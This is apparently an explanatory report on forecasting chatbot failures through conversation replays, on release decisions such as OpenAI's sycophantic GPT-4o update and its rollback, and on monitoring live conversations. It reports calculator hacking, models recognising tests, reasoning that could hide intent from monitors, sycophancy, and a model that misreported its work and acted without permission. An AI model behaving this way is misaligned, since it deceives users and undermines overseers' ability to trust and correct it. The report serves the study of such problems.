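Even with a grader for calculator hacking, the replay badly underestimated its rate. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT‑5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT‑5.2's rate had been 11.0, so a team using the forecast would have expected the problem to nearly disappear, but the rate roughly tripled.

The audit of GPT‑5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, as the third hypothesis predicted. A behaviour that occurs in 2.86 of every 100,000 replies should appear about 20 times in 700,000, and has a 99.5% chance of appearing at least 10 times. Williams and colleagues assumed their audit would find any behaviour that appeared at least 10 times. If the audit can miss such a behaviour, its result is weaker than it seems.

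A related test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives some reason for concern. OpenAI uses a monitor to rate the severity of misbehaviour in internal coding work from 0 to 4. It removed one category at a time from the monitor's instructions to see whether the monitor would still detect those cases. Of the cases that belonged at level 3, the monitor rated 95% at level 2 or higher, but fewer than half at level 3. Human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so they would have missed many of these.

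### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay doesn't reproduce the real product, or because people's conversations have changed. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also having GPT‑5.4 redo replies in its own conversations after release. The forecast divided by the actual rate then splits into two factors:

forecast / actual = (replay of old conversations / replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations / actual).

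The first factor measures the change in conversations, since the model and the replay software are the same on both sides. The second measures the mismatch between the replay and the real product. Suppose the actual rate is 30 per 100,000, while replaying the old conversations gives 20 and replaying the new ones gives 10. The change in conversations doubles the forecast and the mismatch cuts it to a third. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast of 20 is too low by a factor of 1.5.

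In the study, the mismatch between the replay and the product caused most of the largest errors, including most of the error for calculator hacking. With a perfect match, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the mismatch came mainly from using different software to generate the replies, and say they have since fixed this.

These results don't show that changes in users are generally unimportant. Both samples of conversations came from the same product, and the GPT‑5.2 sample ended on 31 January, only six weeks before the GPT‑5.4 sample began on 12 March. Conversations could change much more if a company launched its chatbot in a new country or started offering it to schools.

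The earlier finding that failure rates often vary more during one model's service than between models holds for the median category, but the opposite was true for the categories that varied most. Some of the variation may be chance. About 200,000 conversations over seven weeks is about 27,000 a week, so a failure that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations would appear fewer than three times in a typical week. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period to get a wide range of conversations, but concluded that the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

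#### Replies that depend on tools

Tools make an accurate replay harder. A web search today gives different results from the same search last month, and a model that edits files or sends messages could do damage during the test. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. The second model had the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

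GPT‑5.4 then tried to tell the real continuation of each task from the simulated one. Without the extra information, it mistook the simulation for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, although a different judge might still spot the simulation. Most chatbots use fewer tools than a coding assistant, so a team may only need to save each search result or database response and return it when the new model makes the same request. If the new model makes a different request, the team will need to simulate the response.

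### How many replies a forecast needs

The earlier 3/n rule for failures that a test doesn't find also tells a team how many replies to replay. If a failure occurs with probability p in each reply, the chance that n replies contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this has to be 5%, so

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

A failure that occurs once in 100,000 replies therefore requires about 300,000.

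One case is rarely enough to recognise a new kind of failure, and far from enough to measure a change. The last column below gives the number of replies needed from each version for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, calculated with the formula from the section on groups of users.

| Failure rate | 95% chance of at least 1 case | 95% chance of at least 10 cases | Detecting a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
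| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15,700 | 23,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 157,000 | 236,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1.57 million | 2.36 million |

These numbers assume that the audit or grader recognises every case. If it recognises half of them, the first two columns double.

OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, which leaves out many failures on a very large service. If ChatGPT receives 2.5 billion messages a day, as United Nations University reports, a failure that occurs once in 10 million replies happens 250 times a day. A replay of a million replies would have about a 10% chance of including at least one case.

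Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations in which a rare failure is likely, then correcting for the oversampling when estimating the overall rate. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 replies, but only in the 1% of conversations about medicines. Its rate within that 1% is 1 in 1,000, so a team can expect about three failures from replaying 3,000 of those replies, compared with 300,000 in a random sample. This works only if the team knows which conversations are likely to produce the failure, so it can't replace the random sample or deliberate attempts to make the model fail.

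### Whether a model can recognise the test

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this has already affected results when testing whether models act as their developers intend. Real conversations should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested than invented ones do, and Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT‑5.2.

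| | Real use | Replay | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, calls the conversation a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions that it may be in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| The model reasons about how others will check or grade it | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

The first row shows that traditional tests are easy to recognise, but not that a model recognises them without being asked. The separate copy relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Some users test chatbots or ask for help with schoolwork, which probably explains many of the real conversations that the copy labelled as tests.

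The 26.8% in the second row comes mainly from one test in a suite of 15, which concerns the sabotage of safety evaluations. The model mentioned that it might be in a test 43.7% of the time there, and never in eight of the others. Traditional tests therefore differ greatly in how often they prompt a model to mention being tested, and a team should measure this separately for each one.

The replay was close to real use on all three measures, though somewhat lower on the last two. In a forum discussion of the work by Williams and colleagues, one commenter attributes the lower results to tool errors, which can make a model suspect it is being tested. Such errors also occur in ordinary use, so removing them makes a replay less realistic.

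The last two measures and the deception graders all depend on the model's written reasoning. If a future model leaves its intentions out of that reasoning, a replay could forecast too low a rate of deception because the graders miss it. OpenAI reports in the GPT‑6 Astra system card that the model is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT‑5.6 Sol.

### Replaying public conversations

People outside OpenAI can't replay its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, the public collection of older ChatGPT conversations that LENS used. They had GPT‑5.1, GPT‑5.2 and GPT‑5.4 each write the last reply in 100,000 of them. The forecast failure rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time, compared with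 50% for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended this to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rates. That may be accurate enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but it is rarely accurate enough to tell whether an update has made things worse. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to tools and longer tasks. WildChat has few such conversations. About two-thirds of the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Even so, GPT‑5.1 showed calculator hacking at a similar rate on WildChat and in real use.

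Because WildChat is public, anyone can also use it to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models from four companies this way, using 10,000 prompts and GPT‑5.4 as the judge. For the 11 models that also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial conversations, their ranking was almost identical to Petri's. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that the judge may favour OpenAI's models. They got nearly the same ranking with o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. They have not compared the forecasts for other companies' models with those models' real conversations.

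### What old conversations leave out

The new model writes only one reply in each replayed conversation, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. If the new model would flatter someone in every reply for an hour, a replay won't reproduce the cumulative effect. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. A team should still test long conversations separately, especially those with people in distress.

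The study also includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it leaves out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. People may well choose a temporary chat for their most sensitive questions, so a forecast could be accurate for the conversations studied but wrong for these sensitive ones. Removing personal details can also distort the replay. In the GPT‑5.5 system card, OpenAI suspects that this made some replies appear to contain fabricated facts.

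Old conversations can't show how people will use a new feature, and they underrepresent groups that are growing. In the earlier example of groups A and B, a perfect replay of the old conversations would forecast a failure rate of 1.16%, about half the actual 2.24% once B has grown to 20% of users. If the team can identify B's conversations, it can forecast a rate for each group and weight it by the group's expected share. The team rarely knows these shares in advance, so it should repeat the calculation for several plausible values. If B reaches only 10% of users, the forecast is 1.52%. This correction also assumes that future members of B will resemble current ones.

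The published checks of these forecasts come from OpenAI's own researchers. They reported errors that had favoured their method, which makes their account more credible, but other researchers would need access to private conversations to repeat the main test.

### Use in later releases

OpenAI has kept using replays since the GPT‑5.4 pilot, when it used them mainly to check for serious deterioration. In the April 2026 GPT‑5.5 card, it called the method "still experimental" and warned of significant biases in some estimates. A replay of internal coding work suggested that GPT‑5.5 would misbehave slightly more often than GPT‑5.4, for example by making changes when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of these cases were minor.

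OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) improves the comparison by replaying the same conversations with both GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.6 Sol, so errors that affect both models equally cancel out. OpenAI forecasts that the overall amount of disallowed content will stay about the same, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and bad replies on mental health falling from 0.03% to 0.02%. Either change could be due to chance, because OpenAI used a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories.

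The card also gives a median error of 1.2 times, lower than the 1.5 times in the original study. But this figure compares GPT‑5.5's actual rates with the rates from replaying GPT‑5.5 in its own conversations, an easier test that excludes errors from changes in what people ask.

OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT‑5.5 because it had changed the replay software too much. Such changes seem to affect the forecasts a lot. The harassment forecast fell from 56 per 100,000 replies for GPT‑5.5 in April to 8.6 for GPT‑5.6 Sol in July, but the July card found no significant difference in harassment between the two models, so most of the drop probably comes from the measurement. To carry out the fifth step, a team has to keep a working copy of the old software and graders.

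In September 2026, OpenAI reported a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which GPT‑6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT‑5.6 Sol. By the 3/p rule, a failure must occur in at least 1 in 18,000 tasks for a sample of this size to have a 95% chance of including it.

### A replay with fewer conversations

A company with 20,000 suitable conversations can forecast common failures, such as misread requests, wrong prices or replies in the wrong language, but not failures as rare as most of those in OpenAI's study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a failure rate from 1% to 2%, it needs about 2,300 replies from each version. The study didn't test forecasts of such everyday failures, so the company will have to check their accuracy itself.

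The team should begin by replaying conversations with the version already in service and comparing the results with that version's real replies. If 0.2% of the replayed replies contain wrong prices but the real figure is 1%, the replay isn't ready to forecast pricing errors. The team should first check for a missing system prompt, a different setting or a tool that returns nothing. Once the two rates roughly agree, it can replay the most recent conversations with both the current and new versions, record the forecast for each group of users, and keep the software and graders unchanged until it has checked the forecast after release.

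## Deciding on a release when the evidence conflicts

Test scores, forecasts and the impressions of people who have tried a new version can conflict. In April 2025, an update to GPT‑4o had good scores and a favourable A/B test, but some of OpenAI's own testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI released the update and withdrew it within days. The company has published a detailed account of the decision. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds information from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

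### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

To build such an update, OpenAI tests many small changes to the training separately, combines them into one model and then evaluates that model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they may have caused the flattery.

One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement).

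A small change in the relative weight of two signals can reverse what the model learns. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval counts for a share w of the total and the main signal for the rest, the candid reply gets 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one gets 0.7 + 0.2w. The flattering reply therefore scores higher once w exceeds 0.2. Lambert (2025) adds in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that a model trained on several rewards will improve on whichever is easiest to raise.

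Before the release, OpenAI had four kinds of evidence:

| | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good | No release test for sycophancy |
| Safety tests | High scores | Mostly about harm by malicious users |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Sycophancy was not an explicit part of their testing |
| A/B test | Users seemed to like the new version | No detailed measure of sycophancy |

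OpenAI decided that good metrics and satisfied users outweighed the testers' unease. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. ChatGPT had told one user, who was joking, that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

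OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call". It said that the testers had noticed a problem its other checks missed, and that its offline evaluations had not been broad or deep enough to catch it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff had more specific concerns than OpenAI's account suggests. According to three employees, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem without making it part of the formal review.

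The rollback did not completely remove the flattery either. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI returned to a version from late March, which was also sycophantic, to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic.

The users had changed as well as the model. Requests for deeply personal advice had become more common over the previous year, but OpenAI says it had not made them a primary focus. Agreeing with a dangerous decision can do much more harm than flattering someone's poem. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) mentions a Reddit user who said ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. As in the example of groups A and B, the update made the chatbot worse at a kind of conversation that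 was becoming more common. OpenAI gives no figures for either change, so their separate effects are unknown.

### What an A/B test can show

An A/B test is good evidence of how an update affects the things a team measures. The test assigns users to versions at random, so a change in the user population affects both versions equally and can't explain a difference between them. OpenAI measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. These measure what people liked and whether they came back, but not whether the advice was good for them.

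These averages also change little when harm is rare. Suppose users approve of 80% of conversations, and an update does serious harm in 0.1% of them. Even if every harmed user switches from approval to disapproval, average approval falls by only 0.1 percentage points. By the formula for comparing two groups, the team would need about 2.5 million rated conversations with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If the update also made other users slightly happier, the average would rise.

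A larger test doesn't help if the harmed users like the reply. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a Stanford study, published in *Science* in March 2026, that tested 11 models on personal dilemmas. The models sided with the user 49% more often than people did, so if people took the user's side 40% of the time, the models would do so about 60% of the time. The study's 2,400 participants preferred the flattering replies and became more convinced that they had been right. In an A/B test of approval, such replies would count as an improvement.

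OpenAI's test was also weak because it used some of the same feedback as the training. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will probably earn more of them, whether or not its advice is better. OpenAI had also tested several candidates on users and picked the one that stood out, a version called HH internally. This method favours whatever raises approval, so it also favoured flattery.

Repeat visits are just as hard to interpret. Four employees told the Times that users of HH were more likely to come back every day, which could mean it was more useful or people were becoming dependent on it. An earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though people who were already struggling may simply have used ChatGPT more. OpenAI has acknowledged that it focused too much on short-term feedback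 and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Breaking the results down by group helps if the groups are large enough. varunprajan's blog post *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience* argues that an update can improve the overall figures while making things worse for the most vulnerable users, and that a company as large as OpenAI could probably measure this. A test that gives each version 100,000 users for a week would be too small. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.15%, about 150 users per version would show explicit signs of suicidal planning, but detecting even a doubling in bad replies to them, from 9% to 18%, would take about 220.

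### Hindsight and the testers' veto

OpenAI's mistake in releasing the update was harder to see at the time. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release and that nearly all of them looked good. Researchers tend to trust what they can measure, and new models often feel odd in ways that are hard to describe. He also asks whether the update might have been a much better assistant for most purposes and bad only for personal reflection and debate.

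A company that cancelled every update its testers disliked would lose many good ones. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates with good metrics have a serious hidden fault. If testers feel uneasy about seven of those 10 and 18 of the 90 sound ones, giving them a veto would stop 18 good releases along with the seven bad ones. Testers may also share tastes that most users don't have. Lambert makes a similar criticism of people in leading laboratories, who often use carefully written prompts or special versions of a model and so have a different experience from the average user.

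A short delay does much less harm than a veto. If the team spends a week investigating each of the 25 worrying updates, it delays 18 good releases by a week and has a chance to find the serious faults in the other seven. The investigation should turn the testers' impression into something the team can count. If testers say that a model is too eager to agree, the team can write prompts in which users describe bad plans, have both versions reply, and ask people who don't know which version wrote each reply to mark every endorsement. If the old version endorses 10% of the plans and the new one 25%, about 100 prompts are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

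OpenAI knew enough at the time to run such a test, so its decision is open to criticism even without hindsight. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT‑4o for some time, and its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Replaying recent conversations could also have revealed the flattery before release if a grader or an audit looked for it. OpenAI mistakenly treated the decision as a choice between numbers and impressions when it could have tested whether the impression was right.

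OpenAI has since promised to block releases over issues such as hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if the only evidence is indirect or qualitative and the A/B test looks good. That gives testers more power than a right to delay a release would. This policy makes sense for severe harms, where one wrong release can do far more harm than missing several improvements, but it would probably block too many releases over disputes about tone.

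### Users who preferred the warmer model

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT‑4o in ChatGPT with GPT‑5, a less validating model. Many users had valued GPT‑4o's warmth, and some protested strongly under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT‑4o back for paying users. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would withdraw the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT‑4o each day, and that newer models had better personalities and more settings for warmth and enthusiasm.

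ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so that 0.1% could still be 800,000 people. The share must also have been higher among the paying users who could select the model.

ITPro reports that Altman had promised notice before any future withdrawal, and users got 15 days. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" and complained that OpenAI had not given the promised "plenty of notice".

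Two studies of posts on X show that attachment to GPT‑4o was only one reason users protested its removal. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT‑4o, while 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Many users also resented losing the choice of model. One wrote that losing GPT‑4o without notice was "a huge blow to business".

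In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) used a language model to classify 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. About 40% of the posts clear enough to classify gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT‑4o or opposing changes to it. Of those, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. These figures add up to more than 100% because a post could have two reasons.

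Neither study can show how common these views were among all users, because Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, and people who use a campaign's hashtag are likely to support it. Strong attachment also complicates the evidence. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes the attachment a safety concern. But attachment is not a reason to dismiss complaints about work or missing abilities. In *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025), one English-speaking user complained that the new version had trouble reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself.

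Users' preference for a warm model doesn't justify keeping a sycophantic one, because a chatbot can be friendly while telling someone that their plan is dangerous. A team should therefore measure tone and agreement separately and let users choose only the tone. Commercial pressure can make this difficult. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

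OpenAI is now withdrawing GPT‑5.6, and users mostly complain about losing its abilities. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) quotes users who prefer its writing and say GPT‑6 summarises too much. One calls GPT‑5.6 the only usable model for cybersecurity research. OpenAI says it generally retires models that are two generations old, which frees computing capacity for newer ones. Infobae's *ChatGPT se renueva* (2026), published on 26 November, gives 23 December as the final date, so users have at least 27 days to adapt. A team that plans a withdrawal should use such a period to test the replacement on the tasks for which users say they will miss the old model.

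### A staged release

A staged release limits how many people receive a bad version and gives problems time to appear. A team can proceed as follows:

1. Write down which failures will block the release, with a limit for each. If testers have raised a specific worry, add a test for it.
2. Offer the new version to volunteers. After the GPT‑4o incident, OpenAI said it would do this for some updates in an opt-in "alpha" phase. Volunteers can explain what bothers them, but they don't represent all users, so their approval rate is a poor forecast.
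3. Give the new version to a random 1% of users. Each person should keep the same version throughout, because some effects build up over many conversations.
4. Wait at least two weeks before giving it to more people, then increase the share in steps.
5. Stop if a blocking failure passes its limit or if someone confirms a dangerous new kind of reply. Good early results should not shorten the wait.
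6. Keep the old version ready until the new one has served everyone for several weeks.

For a chatbot with a million weekly users, the first random share is 10,000 people. If the update would seriously harm one user in 1,000, stopping at this stage limits the harm to about 10 people instead of 1,000. But only about 15 of the 10,000 would show explicit signs of suicidal planning, far too few to compare versions. The team therefore has to finish its tests for people in distress before the third step.

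The stopping rule needs to allow for repeated checks. If a team tests for a difference ten times as the results come in, each time at the 5% level, it has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by ten and test at the 0.5% level each time.

Suppose a grader flags one in 1,000 conversations with the old version. If nothing has changed, the team should expect 20 flags after 20,000 conversations with the new one. The probability of getting 33 or more by chance is below 0.5%, so 33 is the limit. If the true rate has doubled, the new version will reach that limit almost nine times out of ten. The old version's rate should come from the 99% of users still on it over the same days, since last month's figure could be out of date.

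Even a careful staged release would probably have missed the flattery in GPT‑4o if OpenAI had looked only at approval and usage at each stage. A team deciding on a release also needs people other than the user to judge a sample of replies. Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply. Outside raters have less reason to enjoy praise meant for the user, but they may not know enough about the user's situation to judge the advice.

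To be ready for a rollback, the team should keep the old model with its system prompt, settings and software, and practise switching back. OpenAI needed about a day to switch ChatGPT back safely, and used a new system prompt as a stopgap. The team should also test the old version for blocking failures, because it can have a milder form of the same fault, as happened when OpenAI returned to the March version.

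### Release decisions since then

OpenAI said after the incident that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and later did the same for emotional reliance. Better tests can stop a bad release, but the underlying problem remains hard to fix. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a Stanford research group on trustworthy AI, told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how developers build and train models.

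On 29 October 2026, OpenAI released another update for which the evidence conflicted. It revised GPT‑6 Luna, the model for people who use ChatGPT without an account or on the Free and Go plans, to make its replies shorter and less flattering. Infobae reports that the new version had higher rates of factual error than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though still lower rates than GPT‑5.6 Luna, the August model. The new version's health scores also fell.

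| GPT‑6 Luna | 7 October | 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| Average reply length (characters) | 3,361 | 2,970 |
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The 3-point drop on MentalHealthBench, OpenAI's test of mental health situations, is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI gives a standard error of about 0.97 points for the new version's score. If the old version's standard error was similar, the drop is about 2.2 times the standard error of the difference between the two scores.

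The expected benefit is harder to assess. According to the technology site Mixed, cited by Infobae, OpenAI's release note contained no comparative results on flattery. Less flattery may be worth a small loss of accuracy, particularly for people seeking personal advice, but outsiders can't judge that without measurements of both.

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled GPT‑6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was better at finishing complex tasks but less reliable when reporting what it had done. It also sometimes went ahead without the user's permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and letting it work through obstacles.

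In both cases, OpenAI had a model that was better by some measures but behaved worse. This time OpenAI had names and tests for the failures, and it treated them as reasons to stop. The circumstances were also different, because OpenAI's models had broken into outside systems that summer and the company was under intense public scrutiny. The decision is therefore only limited evidence of what it would do in an ordinary month. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the Journal's report didn't name the two safety tests on which the model did worse. Without those tests and their scores, outsiders can't tell how much worse the model did or what limit OpenAI applied.

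Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that, after cancelling the release, OpenAI planned to keep the same base model, investigate the cause and use further training to reward the correct behaviour. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that its successor, GPT‑6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November. Customers therefore got a new version of Astra between two and a half and seven weeks later than planned.

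## Watching live conversations and raising an alarm

Once every user has the new version, the team can no longer compare it with an old version serving the same people on the same days. It has to tell from the conversations alone whether the chatbot is getting worse. Users' ratings, what they write or do after a bad reply, automatic graders and human reviewers can all help. But each of these signals can change while the failure rate stays the same, so the team needs to know how each one can mislead before using it to trigger an alarm.

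### What users reveal

Few users rate a reply, and those who do are not typical. Suppose 10% of conversations are bad, and users rate 3% of the bad ones and 1% of the good ones. A quarter of all ratings will then be negative. If a redesigned button doubles the ratings of good conversations, the negative share falls to 14%, even though the chatbot hasn't improved. A team has another reason to distrust ratings if it also trains its model on them, as OpenAI did before GPT‑4o became too flattering.

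Implicit signs are more plentiful. A dissatisfied user may rephrase the question, correct the chatbot or leave. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers and used their webcams to track where they looked. With these signals, a model predicted people's preferences with 64% accuracy, up from 55%. The gain is useful for research, but few users would agree to eye tracking while they use a chatbot.

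#### Earlier dialogue systems

Researchers were looking for such signs long before today's chatbots. *The dialogue breakdown detection challenge* (2016) describes a contest that Higashinaka, Funakoshi and colleagues ran in 2015 to find the messages that make a conversation with a machine break down. For the third challenge, 30 people labelled each message from the system as a breakdown, a possible breakdown or neither. According to *Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems* (2020), the majority chose "breakdown" for 39% of the 2,000 English test messages and "possible breakdown" for another 23%. *ChatChecker* (2025) merges these two labels because the distinction between them is unclear. Today's graders do much the same job. *Detect, Explain, Escalate* (2025), for example, prompts a language model to say whether the latest message is a breakdown, why,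 and how confident it is.

Entrants in the third challenge had to judge each message without seeing what came next. That restriction makes sense for a system meant to stop a bad message before sending it, but a monitoring team can also read the user's answer, which makes the task much easier. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a chatbot that estimated from the user's latest message whether the user was satisfied. When the user seemed dissatisfied, it replied, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and learned from the answer. They compared several ways to detect dissatisfaction. In the table, precision is the share of detections that were correct, and recall is the share of dissatisfied users that the method found.

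| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's uncertainty about its own reply | 39% | 99% |
| A list of typical complaints | 91% | 27% |
| A classifier trained on 1,000 rated examples | 84% | 84% |
| A classifier trained on 40,000 rated examples | 96% | 84% |

The chatbot's uncertainty was almost useless for detecting dissatisfied users, because it found nearly all of them only by flagging nearly everyone. The classifier would probably do worse on real traffic, because the researchers discarded every reply that paid workers had rated 2 on a scale of 1 to 5, which removed many of the difficult cases.

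Amazon used implicit signs on a much larger scale. In *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues (2019) analysed three months of anonymised requests to the voice assistant Alexa from millions of customers. When Alexa misheard "play imagine dragons" as "play maj and dragons", some people gave up and others tried again. For each request, the system estimated how often people followed it with each of the other requests, and how often each one ended in success. If a different wording was more likely to succeed, Alexa silently substituted it. In an A/B test, this reduced the defect rate by more than 30%.

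Some substitutions were wrong. Alexa changed a request for the album "Carter Five" to "Carter Four", probably because people who couldn't get the first had settled for the second. Rephrasing can therefore mean that a user has given up on the original request. For this reason among others, Ponnusamy and colleagues sent a sample of traffic to human annotators every week rather than relying on automatic signals alone.

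Leaving is harder to interpret for a chatbot than it was for Alexa. Ponnusamy and colleagues counted a user's leaving as a failure when Alexa had just been unable to carry out a request. A chatbot rarely indicates that it has failed, so a user who leaves after a fluent wrong answer looks the same as one who got what they wanted. The signals also change once a team acts on them. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022), a later Alexa paper, warns that users' feedback after a substitution is a response to the substitution. A system that ignores this increasingly keeps bad substitutions and rejects good ones.

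#### Feedback in chatbot logs

Feedback is very common in conversations with today's chatbots if it is defined broadly. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 34 conversations from WildChat and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages. Most of it was negative, but their definition includes requests for more information, such as asking the chatbot to label the axis of a graph. People often make such requests while working towards what they want, so the number of feedback messages does not show how often the chatbot fails.

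Detecting feedback automatically was also difficult. GPT‑4o mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Newer models may well do better. Praise was not a reliable guide either. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and Liu and colleagues found users praising the chatbot for complying with requests it should have refused. A team that counts praise as success could therefore mistake a failing safeguard for an improvement.

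Liu and colleagues concluded that feedback was too noisy to train on reliably. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the models that judged the results are partly at fault. They took 500 good replies and made four faulty versions of each, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it would erase every user instead of just the inactive ones. They asked two models to improve each reply, with and without a user's complaint about it. They repeated the experiment with 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

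| Share of faults fixed | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted faults, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Inserted faults, Qwen3‑8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, Qwen3‑8B | 26% | 53% |

A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged the two revisions without seeing the complaint. When only the revision made with the complaint had fixed an inserted fault, the judge preferred it 81% of the time for Qwen's revisions but only 55% of the time for Gemini's. In real conversations, the figures were 54% and 34%. The real-conversation results are weaker evidence because the automatic labels for "fixed" agreed with human labels only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement), compared with a kappa of 0.81 for the inserted faults.

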